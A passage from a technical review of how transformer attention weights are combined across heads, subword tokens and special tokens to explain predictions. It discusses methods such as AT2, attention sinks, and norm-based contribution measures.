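Coefficients of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for the three heads would give "Roman" a value of 0.41 and "abdicated" 0.14. Swapping the first two coefficients would give "Roman" 0.14 and "abdicated" 0.49. The mean is the special case where every coefficient is $1/H$, with $H$ the number of heads.

The example also shows that cutting a removable head can greatly change the explanation even if the model behaves as before. Suppose that head 3 could be cut without changing any label. The mean of the two remaining heads would be 0.275 for "Roman", 0.315 for "abdicated" and 0.035 for the separator, which would go from the largest value to nearly the smallest. The maximum has the same problem, since the separator would drop from 0.85 to 0.05.

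Researchers still routinely average heads, partly because it is easy. *InfoMem* (2026) scores how useful a piece of context is for answering a question. For two of its scores, it averages all the heads in the final layer of a small language model, then measures the attention weight from the tokens of the correct answer to the context.

### What the mean and the maximum track in a one-layer model

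Whether the mean or the maximum is closer to what a model uses is hard to work out for a full transformer. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked it out for a much simpler one. Their model has a single attention layer and decides whether a film review is positive or negative. Only the CLS token's query matters, so each head has one row of weights, and $a_j^h$ now stands for the weight that CLS gives to token $j$. Each head averages its value vectors with these weights, and a vector $w^h$ turns the result into a number. The model's output is the mean of these numbers:

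$$f(x) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h w^h \cdot \sum_j a_j^h\, v_j^h.$$

A positive $f(x)$ means a positive review. Lopardo and colleagues defined averaged and maximum explanations as in the table above, and compared both with the gradient of $f$ with respect to a token's vector $x_j$.

A small change in $x_j$ affects the output in two ways. It alters the token's value, and it alters the token's key, which changes how much weight every token gets. In the notation used here, their theorem puts the two together as

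$$\nabla_{x_j} f = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_j^h \left[\, W_V^h w^h + \frac{w^h \cdot \left(v_j^h - \bar v^h\right)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_K^h q^h \right],$$

where $\bar v^h = \sum_m a_m^h v_m^h$ is the head's weighted average of all the values. The first term in the brackets is the effect through the value. The second is the effect through the weights, and it disappears if the token's value equals the average, because giving more weight to a typical token doesn't change the result.

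The formula multiplies the whole bracket by the weight $a_j^h$, then averages over heads. If the brackets were the same for every head and token, the gradient would be exactly proportional to the mean attention weight. The brackets differ, but the mean still has some connection with the gradient because both average over heads. The maximum lacks this connection because it uses only one head's weight, while every head contributes to the gradient.

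A gradient is a vector, so comparing it with an attention weight requires turning it into one number. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the averaged explanation correlates with two common choices, the average of the gradient's components and the sum of their absolute values. They say the same does not hold for the maximum explanation, or for the gradient's ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares). They attribute this to the gradient being roughly linear in the weights. That can't fully explain why the sum of absolute values correlates when the ordinary length does not, because neither is linear and both double when the gradient doubles.

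Unlike the formula, the mean and maximum attention weights don't account for how the output layer uses each head. If $w^3$ were zero, the bracket for head 3 in the table would vanish, and the separator would have almost no effect through attention. It would still have the highest mean and the highest maximum. The bracket can also make a token count against a label, which attention weights can't show because they are positive. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues print, the mean and the maximum both rank "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods they tried does.

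They found something similar for LIME, which alters the input by hiding random sets of words. For long texts without repeated words, the LIME score of token $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2H}\sum_h w^h \cdot \left(a_j^h v_j^h - \tilde a_j^h \tilde v_j^h\right),$$

where the tilde marks the weight and value of the "unknown" token that LIME puts in the word's place. This formula averages over heads too. It compares the word with its replacement, so a word can have a large weight and a score near zero if the replacement would have contributed the same.

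The result favours the mean over the maximum, but only for this model. The model averages over heads to produce its output, which already suits the mean. It also has no residual connection or feed-forward network, so all information about a token has to pass through the attention weights. In a tagger, by contrast, the residual connection carries information in the vector at "Roman" past attention. Lopardo and colleagues warn that their correlation may not hold in deeper models.

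They did one check on a model with six layers and six heads per layer. For a single negative review, they compared LIME's scores with the mean attention weights in the first layer and found a correlation of −0.42. When they ignored the sign of LIME's scores, the correlation rose to 0.67, which suggests that attention was somewhat related to how much a word mattered but not to which label it favoured. One review is very little evidence, and they did not report the maximum for comparison.

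### Trying hundreds of combinations

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, did not commit to one rule. They fine-tuned BERT and a smaller relative, DistilBERT, to classify texts, and then built many explanations of each prediction from the same attention weights. For $H$ heads, one can take the mean, take the product or select a single head, which makes $2 + H$ options. The same operations on $M$ layers give $2 + M$ options. The result is a grid of weights between tokens, and they read scores from it in four ways: the weights that CLS gives out, the weights that CLS receives, the average of each column and the largest value in each column. The total is

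$$(2 + H) \times (2 + M) \times 4.$$

BERT-base therefore has 784 possible explanations for one prediction, and BERT-large would have 1,872. These counts exclude taking the maximum over heads, which Agarwal and colleagues tried.

To choose among the explanations, Mylonas and colleagues replaced each token in turn with the "unknown" token and recorded how far the probability of the predicted label fell. A good explanation should rank the tokens with the largest drops first. For positive weights, their score is

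$$\text{RFT} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \frac{p(x) - p(x^{(-j)})}{r_j},$$

where $S$ is the number of tokens, $p(x^{(-j)})$ is the probability without token $j$, and $r_j$ is the token's rank in the explanation. RFT stands for ranked faithful truthfulness. Dividing by the rank makes the top few tokens count most. For every input, the method computes all the explanations and keeps the one with the highest RFT.

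On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the second sentence either follows from the first or contradicts it, this raised BERT's average RFT to 0.636. The most common choice, the mean over heads and layers read from CLS, scored 0.246, and LIME scored 0.292. The table below gives BERT's results on the five datasets that have human rationales, the words or sentences that people marked as the reasons for the label. The score against rationales is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the marked words rank near the top. The last column is for choosing one combination on an initial set of inputs and keeping it for all later ones.

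| Dataset | RFT, mean | RFT, best per input | Rationales, mean | Rationales, best per input | Rationales, one fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.455 | 0.528 | 0.366 | 0.369 | 0.374 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer (abstracts) | 0.239 | 0.349 | 0.554 | 0.511 | 0.557 |
| Movies (reviews) | 0.132 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 0.188 | 0.183 |
| Hummingbird (writing style) | 0.226 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.479 | 0.483 |
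| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.246 | 0.636 | 0.411 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

The large RFT gains are hard to interpret because the same measure is used both to select the best explanation and to score it. The best of 784 explanations is bound to score well, even if some of its success is luck. Against the human rationales, the gains are much smaller, and on the cancer abstracts the score falls from 0.554 to 0.511. The fixed choice does slightly better than the choice per input on four of the five datasets, which would be surprising if each input needed its own way of combining heads.

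Human rationales measure plausibility, so they are not a clean test of faithfulness either. The fixed choice is a fairer check because it does not adapt to each new input. It clearly improved on the mean on e-SNLI, with an RFT of 0.453 against 0.246, but made almost no difference on HateXplain (0.465 against 0.455) or the cancer abstracts (0.240 against 0.239).

The search also makes the attention weights nearly redundant. To compute RFT, the method has to remove each token and record the drop. Sorting the tokens by those drops gives the highest RFT that any ranking with positive scores can reach, so the drops could serve as the explanation without the attention weights.

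Mylonas and colleagues also counted how often each option gave the best explanation, judged by the human rationales. The mean over heads was best in 27% of cases, the product in 1%, and most individual heads in 5% to 7%. With 14 options for combining 12 heads, chance would give each option about 7%, so the mean did much better than chance and most single heads did no better. This is some evidence for using the mean as a default, though other options were best in almost three quarters of cases.

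Another option is to pool the scores from before softmax, which avoids normalizing each head separately and allows negative values. Averaged over heads and layers, these scores came last of the ten methods on RFT, often because every token ended up with a negative score. On the rationales, where only the order of the tokens counts, they did about as well as the mean of the softmax weights on most of the datasets.

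### Learning how much each head counts

The search over combinations needs new removals for every input. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) do the removals once, on training examples, and use them to learn how much each head should count. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), estimates how much each part of the input influenced a passage generated by a language model. They call these parts sources, and a source can be a sentence or a single token.

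For each head, AT2 takes the attention weights that the output gives to the source, adds them up over the source's tokens and averages them over the output's tokens. If $Y$ is the set of output tokens and $a_{ij}^{\ell h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$ while the model generates token $i$, then

$$A_s^{\ell h} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} a_{ij}^{\ell h}, \qquad \tau_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_s^{\ell h}.$$

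The score of source $s$ is $\tau_s$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for one head. The coefficients are the same for every input, so a new explanation requires no further removals.

To learn the coefficients for the heads, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 altered versions of each, dropping each source with a probability of one half. They dropped a source by preventing all heads from attending to it. For each version, they recorded how likely the model was to produce its original output. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the remaining sources tracked that likelihood as closely as possible. Training began with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging the heads, so any change from there reflects evidence that some heads predict the effects of removing sources better than others.

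One of their examples pairs a report of an American football game with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. The model answers that he made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to those three numbers, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated words. Plain averaging across heads gives the highest score to a token with no obvious link to the answer, while AT2 gives high scores to the relevant tokens.

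AT2 was tested on three models by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring how much less likely the output became. A second test checked whether the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sources. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging on both tests, and it also beat a gradient method. Averaging was not always bad, but it did very poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked. AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate model of removal effects for each example, which takes at least 32 extra runs of the language model per example.

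These tests are a fairer check on AT2 than RFT was on the search, because the test examples are new and the coefficients stay fixed. AT2 also performed about as well with coefficients learned from general instructions as with those learned from the task itself. But its training and tests both treat a source as influential if removing it makes the output less likely, so success means that a weighted sum of attention weights can predict the effects of removing sources.

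The largest learned coefficients are in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but are spread more evenly in the other two models, so they don't suggest a simple rule that could replace training. A method that reads only the final layer, as *InfoMem* does, could miss most of the useful heads in a model like Phi-3.5-mini.

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) found less of an advantage in a later study, *Tokengeist*. They tried to trace statements in long conversations, in which an assistant uses tools such as a booking system, back to the turns they came from. They applied AT2 and plain averaging both in a single pass over the whole conversation and recursively, tracing each relevant turn back to earlier ones. The table gives F1 scores for the links between turns on two sets of conversations.

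| Model and conversations | Mean, single pass | AT2, single pass | Mean, recursive | AT2, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ConFETTI | 39.5 | 39.6 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TauBench | 20.3 | 17.0 | 52.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ConFETTI | 39.5 | 40.7 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TauBench | 20.6 | 19.1 | 55.0 | 62.8 |

AT2 beats the mean in four of the eight comparisons and loses in the other four, and the largest gap, 12.2 points, favours the mean. Tang and colleagues scored the methods against reference answers from other language models, which had worked out which turns contained the information. They didn't remove those turns to see whether the output changed, and in most of the tests, the model whose attention they read hadn't written the conversation. The results don't contradict the removal tests, but they suggest that coefficients trained to predict removal effects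 have no general advantage at finding where information came from.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues concede that attention weights are an imperfect basis for attribution even after training. One reason is that attention informs the probabilities of all possible outputs, not just the one the model produces. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to tokens that support each of them, and the weights don't show which tokens support which word. A tagger has the same problem with a name like Washington, where some of the attention may support "location" and some "person".

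They also concede that AT2 ignores interactions between tokens, because it adds up a separate score for each source. This matters when word and context are redundant. The invented probabilities for the Romanov sentence were 0.98 with both sources, 0.95 with the word alone, and 0.94 with the context alone. If we add a fourth, 0.20 with neither, the additive scores that best fit all four cases are 0.395 for the word and 0.385 for the context. (AT2 uses log-odds instead of probabilities, which changes the numbers but not the problem.) These scores imply that removing the word would lower the probability by 0.395, but with the context still present, the drop is only 0.04. No choice of coefficients for the heads can fix this, because the error comes from adding the two scores.

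## From subword tokens to one value for the word and one for the context

Combining the heads leaves one value per token. "Romanov" has two tokens and its context has several, so producing one value for the word and one for the context requires another aggregation rule, this time over tokens. The choice of rule can reverse which of the two appears to contribute more, even with the same attention weights and treatment of heads.

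### From tokens to words

A common way to get from tokens to words comes from Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*. To find the grammatical heads described earlier, they needed weights between words, but about 8% of the words in their data had more than one token. They add up the weights going to a word's tokens and average the weights coming from them. For an attending word $U$ with $|U|$ tokens and a receiving word $V$, this gives

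$$A_{UV} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U}\sum_{j \in V} a_{ij}.$$

The results are still shares. Adding them up over all receiving words, with CLS and SEP treated as words of their own, gives

$$\sum_V A_{UV} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U}\sum_j a_{ij} = \frac{1}{|U|}\cdot |U| = 1,$$

because every token gives out a total of 1.

Taking a mean or a maximum over the receiving tokens breaks this property. In head 1 of the earlier example, "Roman" gives 0.50 to itself, 0.40 to "##ov" and 0.10 to everything else. With the sum, the word gets 0.90 and the weights to all the words add up to 1. With the mean, the word gets 0.45 and the total is 0.55, and with the maximum, it gets 0.50 and the total is 0.60. The mean also depends on how WordPiece splits the word. If "Romanov" were a single token and received the same 0.90, its mean would double, even though the head would attend to the name just as much.

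*BERTering RAMS* (2020), a study of how BERT links events to their participants, uses the same rule, as does *Logion* (Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), which looks for grammatical heads in a BERT model of premodern Greek. The rule suits their purpose of finding the word that a given word attends to most, but it is less suited to explaining a label. BERT's classifier reads only the final vector at "Roman", so the attention weights from "##ov" in the last layer cannot affect the label of "Romanov". Averaging over the attending tokens still lets those weights determine half of the result.

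Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out split words. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, asked whether a translation model attends more to the context when it translates an ambiguous German noun. They took the maximum over heads and skipped every ambiguous noun that had been split. To their surprise, the average weight on the ambiguous noun itself was 0.74, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general and 0.57 for all unsplit tokens. These are all averages of single-token weights, so differences in the number of tokens per word can't explain the result. But leaving out subword tokens removed 32% of all tokens, and they acknowledge that this makes their analysis partly a study of frequent words. This approach would be worse for named entities, because so many names are split.

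The conversion doesn't always matter much. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) examined attention to Java code and found similar results whether the samples contained only unsplit tokens or split tokens that had been put back together. But it did not compare a word of one or two tokens with a whole sentence, which is the comparison where the choice of rule matters most.

### The effect of group size

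Suppose that a head ignores what the tokens are and gives each of $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$. The target word has $w$ tokens and the context has $c$. The three rules then give:

| Rule over tokens | Word | Context | Word and context in a ten-token sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Maximum | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| Sum | $w/n$ | $c/n$ | 0.20 and 0.80 |

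The last column uses the full Romanov sentence and counts CLS and SEP as context for the moment.

The mean and the maximum are the same for the word and the context because no token stands out. The sum is four times as large for the context because the context has four times as many tokens. All three are correct but measure different things. The sum is the natural choice for measuring how much of a head's output comes from each group, since the output is a weighted sum over tokens. But it also makes the context look more important in longer sentences, even if the head attends to all tokens equally. Dividing each sum by its value under uniform attention corrects for length, but the result is just the mean multiplied by $n$.

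The mean has the opposite problem, because irrelevant words dilute the relevant ones. Suppose the two tokens of the name get 0.20 each, and one verb in a 30-token context gets 0.60 while the other 29 tokens get nothing. The context has the larger sum, 0.60 to 0.40, but the name has the larger mean, 0.20 to 0.02. Adding more irrelevant words to the context would widen the gap between the means.

Small weights don't lower a group's maximum, but a larger group has more chances to contain a large weight. If ten different weights were assigned at random to ten tokens, two of which form a name, the largest weight would fall outside the name 80% of the time.

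### Why BERT's two values might have come out similar

These effects may explain why Agarwal and colleagues found similar values for word and context in BERT. The explanation below is an inference from the arithmetic.

With the mean, both values will be close to $1/n$ whenever the pooled weights are close to uniform, whatever the model does with the name. Clark and colleagues found that some heads, especially in the lower layers of BERT-base, spread their attention so broadly that no single word gets more than about 10%. Averaging 16 heads that attend to different tokens evens out the weights further.

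For the maximum, a rough calculation shows how much the number of heads matters. Suppose that each head has a 20% chance of giving some token of the name a weight above 0.5, and a 40% chance of doing so for some token of the context. If the heads were independent, the chance that at least one of 16 heads does so would be

$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97 \quad \text{for the name}, \qquad 1 - 0.6^{16} \approx 0.9997 \quad \text{for the context}.$$

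In this model, heads attend strongly to the context twice as often as to the word, yet the maximum will almost always be above 0.5 for both. Real heads are not independent, and Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer tend to behave alike, so the effect is probably weaker within one layer. Taking the maximum over all 384 heads of BERT-large would strengthen it.

### The example with two final numbers

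The shortened sentence "Romanov abdicated the throne" shows how much the values depend on the rule for combining weights. The name has two tokens and the context has three. The table combines the attention weights from "Roman" in the three invented heads, first over heads and then over tokens. In the last column, CLS and SEP count as context.

| Over heads, then over tokens | Word | Context | Context with CLS and SEP |
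|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, then mean | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Mean, then maximum | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Maximum, then maximum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Maximum, then mean | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Mean, then sum | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

Without the special tokens, the word has the higher value under three rules and the context under two. Of the rules that Agarwal and colleagues tried, taking the mean at both steps favours the word here, while taking the maximum at both steps favours the context.

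With the sum, counting the special tokens as context raises the context's value from slightly below the word's to nearly twice the word's. Almost all of this increase comes from the 0.85 that head 3 assigns to SEP. Strictly, CLS and SEP belong to neither the word nor the context. With the sum, they are easy to report separately: 0.35 for the word, 0.31 for the context and 0.35 for the special tokens, which add up to 1 apart from rounding.

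### Attention sinks

Head 3 is invented, but heads like it are common. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base goes to SEP. Their inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so uniform attention would have given each separator less than 1%. Positions that get large weights for no obvious reason in their content are called attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the sinks in BERT-type models are mostly CLS and SEP. In models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that the first token gets almost 80% of the attention for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B.

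Clark and colleagues found little sign that SEP collects information about the whole sentence, since it gives more than 90% of its own attention to itself and the other separator. Weight on SEP therefore doesn't appear to be indirect weight on the context. They suggest that a head attends to SEP when the head's function doesn't apply to the current word. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. They also found that from layer 5 onward, where attention to SEP becomes high, changing the weight on SEP has very little effect on BERT's training loss.

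A head must put its weight somewhere because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this makes a sink necessary for a simple task. The model has to output the average of the tokens so far at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model that does this with almost no error must give nearly all its weight to the first token at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction. If the weight stayed on ordinary tokens, their values would have to be almost zero for the output to be zero, and then the model couldn't recover their average at the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have such a sink at some position. Replacing softmax with a function whose weights needn't sum to 1 removes the need for a sink.

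*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that language models trained with unnormalized sigmoid attention predict text about as well as ordinary ones but have no attention sinks. The sinks return when the weights have to sum to 1.

A large weight on a sink can add very little to the output if the sink's value vector is short. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. They argue that sinks are useful because sinks limit how much tokens mix. When they removed the first token, the attention maps became smoother, and changing one word in the prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", had a much larger effect on the vectors of the other tokens.

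However, a sink can affect the output. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a two-layer construction in which the tokens after a separator attend to it, and its value marks each of them with a tag. The second layer then uses the tag to select which tokens to average. In a model that works this way, discarding the weight on SEP would remove information that the output depends on.

### Dropping sinks and rescaling the rest

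The usual remedy is to set the weights on special tokens to zero and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1. If $m_j$ is 1 for tokens to keep and 0 for the others, the new weights are

$$a^*_j = \frac{a_j m_j}{\sum_k a_k m_k}.$$

Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, applied this to NLLB-200, a translation model in which 83% to 91% of the attention from the translation to the source text went to punctuation, language tags and special tokens. Their measure of how close the average weights were to a uniform distribution rose from 36.7% to 70.7% after filtering, and they conclude that the raw weights seriously underestimate how widely the model attends to content. But removing a large peak from any distribution tends to make it more even, so the increase doesn't show that the filtered weights are closer to what the model uses.

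They rescale each head before averaging, and the order affects the result. In the example, averaging the heads first and then dropping CLS and SEP gives the word 0.53 and the context 0.47. Dropping them within each head and then averaging gives the word 0.48 and the context 0.52, so the larger share switches again, this time to the context. The difference comes from head 3, which puts only 0.10 of its weight outside CLS and SEP, 0.04 on the word and 0.06 on the context. Rescaling turns these into 0.40 and 0.60, so head 3 counts as much in the average as the other two heads, which put much more weight on the word and context.

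*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of this rescaling. In a survey of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, about 60% of the attention went to sinks, which Oskin interprets as heads contributing nothing. At the two layers tested, moving the weight from the sinks and spreading it evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off entirely. Rescaling the printed weights doesn't change the model, and it distributes the weight proportionally rather than evenly, but it makes a head look always active when it isn't.

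A cleaner heat map can also appear without any change in what the model does. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) took models that answer questions about images and edited the sinks among the image tokens so that they no longer attracted attention. In four of the models, the most-attended image token had never been inside the relevant part of the picture, but after the edit it was there in 16% to 72% of the images. The total attention to that part stayed the same, because the freed weight went to a sink in the text. Most models gave practically the same output as before, but Gemma-4's output changed, so its image sinks apparently served some function.

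It also isn't obvious which tokens to drop. Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's deepest layers often attend to full stops and commas, which would normally count as context. Mutisya and Mugane remove punctuation, but a comma can be evidence in named entity recognition, as in "Paris, Texas". *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports further sinks that appear in the middle layers of language models, sometimes for only a few layers, so removing just the first token would miss them.

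### Heads that join the pieces of a word

The weights between "Roman" and "##ov" pose a different problem. They stay inside the target word, so every rule above counts them as word contribution. But some heads seem to specialize in joining the pieces of a word, which a model has to do before it can use the name as evidence.

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, found a head in a translation model that put 99% of its weight on pieces of the same word as the attending token. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found similar heads in the lower layers of a language model. They were among the most important heads in their layers when the model processed the later pieces of a word, and unimportant otherwise. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, show a similar head in Pythia 2.8B. In this head, the last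 token of a four-token word attends most strongly to the word's first token, and the pattern disappears if the four tokens don't form a word.

A word's tokens are joined in the early layers. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, measured attention from the second token to the first in 5,571 two-token words in Llama 2 7B. It was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90%. By comparison, attention from single-token words to the token before them, which belongs to a different word, started lower but was higher in later layers. To check whether the last token had come to represent the whole word, they inserted its vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

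Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the role of attention more directly in the same model. They split common words artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The model recovered "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. They then copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (counting from 0) from "poor" into "error". Across thousands of such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way to the vector of the copied word. On a measure that allows a fair comparison, the effect was about eight times as large as for ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat".

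Three heads accounted for most of the effect, which came almost entirely from the value vectors at the first piece. Copying only the attention weights changed almost nothing. So the weights from "or" to the piece before it can be nearly the same whether the model is assembling "poor" or "error", and whether or not it succeeds.

If the representation of "Roman" already includes the relevant information from "##ov", attention to "##ov" can drop by layer 20 even though the Slavic ending still matters. In the early layers, a large weight may reflect only how the model combines the pieces of the name, regardless of which evidence the label ends up depending on. Such weights would raise the word's score for split names but not for single-token names, so an average over a whole dataset would partly measure how often WordPiece splits names.

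How far these findings apply to BERT is uncertain. Llama 2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so only the last piece of a word can receive information from the whole word. In BERT, every piece can receive it, and the label comes from the first piece. Correia and colleagues found a head that joins pieces in a translation model's encoder, which processes text in both directions. This suggests that joining isn't limited to left-to-right models.

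Lad and colleagues also point to evidence that early layers combine the words of a multi-word name, such as a first name and surname. If BERT does this with "Nicholas Romanov", then "Nicholas" is part of the context only because the task tags one word at a time. Treating the full name as the target would count all the weight on "Nicholas" toward the target instead of the context, with no change in the model.

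## What an attention weight leaves out within a layer

Every aggregation rule so far uses only the weights, but a layer's output also depends on the vectors that the weights multiply, as Busigin and Pinter's copying experiment showed, and on the residual connection. Including these can lower the estimated share of a layer's information that comes from the context from over 90% to less than 20%.

### The attention block as a sum of vectors

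Write $f^h(x_j) = x_j W_V^h W_O^h$ for the vector that head $h$ would add to the output if it gave all its weight to token $j$. This is the transformed value vector. The attention block, which consists of attention, the residual connection and layer normalization, then has the output

$$y_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, f^h(x_j)\Big),$$

apart from some constant vectors omitted here.

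Layer normalization acts on the total, which seems to rule out dividing the output among the tokens. It subtracts the average $m$ of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation $s$, multiplies each component by a learned number and adds a constant vector $\beta$. But Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that one can normalize each term separately, as long as every term uses the standard deviation of the total. If $u$ is the total inside the brackets and $\gamma$ holds the learned numbers, then

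$$g(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(u)} \odot \gamma, \qquad y_i = g(x_i) + \sum_j g\Big(\sum_h a_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)\Big) + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. This is exact. The output is a sum of one vector per token, plus the residual vector and a constant. An attention weight is only the number in front of $f^h(x_j)$. It doesn't reveal how long that vector is or which way it points, and the residual vector has no attention weight at all.

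### Large weights on short vectors

A weight of 0.85 on a vector of length 0.2 adds less to the output than a weight of 0.10 on a vector of length 2. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length (norm) of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, in place of the weight. For a whole layer, they add up the vectors from all heads before taking the length:

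$$\Big\lVert \sum_h a_{ij}^h f^h(x_j) \Big\rVert.$$

This removes the need to choose between a mean and a maximum over heads, because it combines the heads as the model does. If two heads add opposite vectors from the same token, the vectors cancel here too.

In a test of BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages, the length of $f(x)$ varied by about 22% around its average within a typical head. In the head with the most variation, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with equal attention weights could make contributions that differed about thirteenfold in length.

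Vector lengths made the biggest difference for special tokens and punctuation. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. The heads thus tend to give SEP larger weights when its vector is shorter. Measured by weighted length, special tokens and punctuation contributed little, which supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to SEP when the head's function does not apply.

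Ignoring vector length therefore inflates the context's share relative to the word's if CLS and SEP count as context. Excluding them removes most of that problem, but rare and common words still differ. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector, so rarer words had longer vectors. Frequency rank's correlation with the weights was only 0.06. Weights therefore tend to understate the contribution of a rare name compared with "the", but they also understate that of a rare word in the context, such as "abdicated".

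Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, using sentence pairs in which human annotators had marked the corresponding words. They linked each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight, or the largest weighted length, when the English word was the model's input. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with weighted lengths, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Much of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which got large weights but had a short vector.

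### Contributions that cancel

Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map of them can't show when one token's contribution cancels part of another's. Suppose that in one head, "Roman" attends to SEP with weight 0.6 and to "abdicated" with weight 0.4, and that the transformed value vectors have just two components: $(-2, 1)$ for SEP and $(6, 0)$ for "abdicated". The weighted vectors are $(-1.2, 0.6)$ and $(2.4, 0)$, and the head's output is their sum, $(1.2, 0.6)$. SEP has the larger weight, but its main effect is to cancel half of the first component contributed by "abdicated".

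Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure this by projecting each weighted vector onto the output. Within one head with output $o_i$, the contribution weight of token $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big),$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The second form separates the attention weight from the vector's relative length and its direction. A negative value means that the token opposes the output, and a value near zero means that it adds something at right angles to it. The values sum to 1, because the weighted vectors sum to the output.

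| Token | Attention weight | Share of weighted length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.60 |
| abdicated | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.60 |

With only two vectors, the one with the greater weighted length always has the greater contribution weight, but with three or more, a longer vector can have a smaller contribution weight because of its direction. For example, if three tokens each add $(2, 0)$ and a fourth adds $(0, 3)$, the fourth has the longest vector but a contribution weight of only 0.20, while each of the others has 0.27.

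To compare heads, Cunningham and Cirone replace the head's output with the combined output of all heads, $o_i = \sum_h o_i^h$:

$$\hat c_{ij}^{\,h} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}.$$

These values sum to 1 over all heads and tokens. A head that adds almost nothing gets a total near zero, even though its attention weights sum to 1. A head whose output partly cancels the others' can get a negative total. Adding up the values separately for the two tokens of "Romanov", the context and the special tokens would give three numbers that account for the whole attention output. These numbers would not always be shares, because some could be negative or greater than 1.

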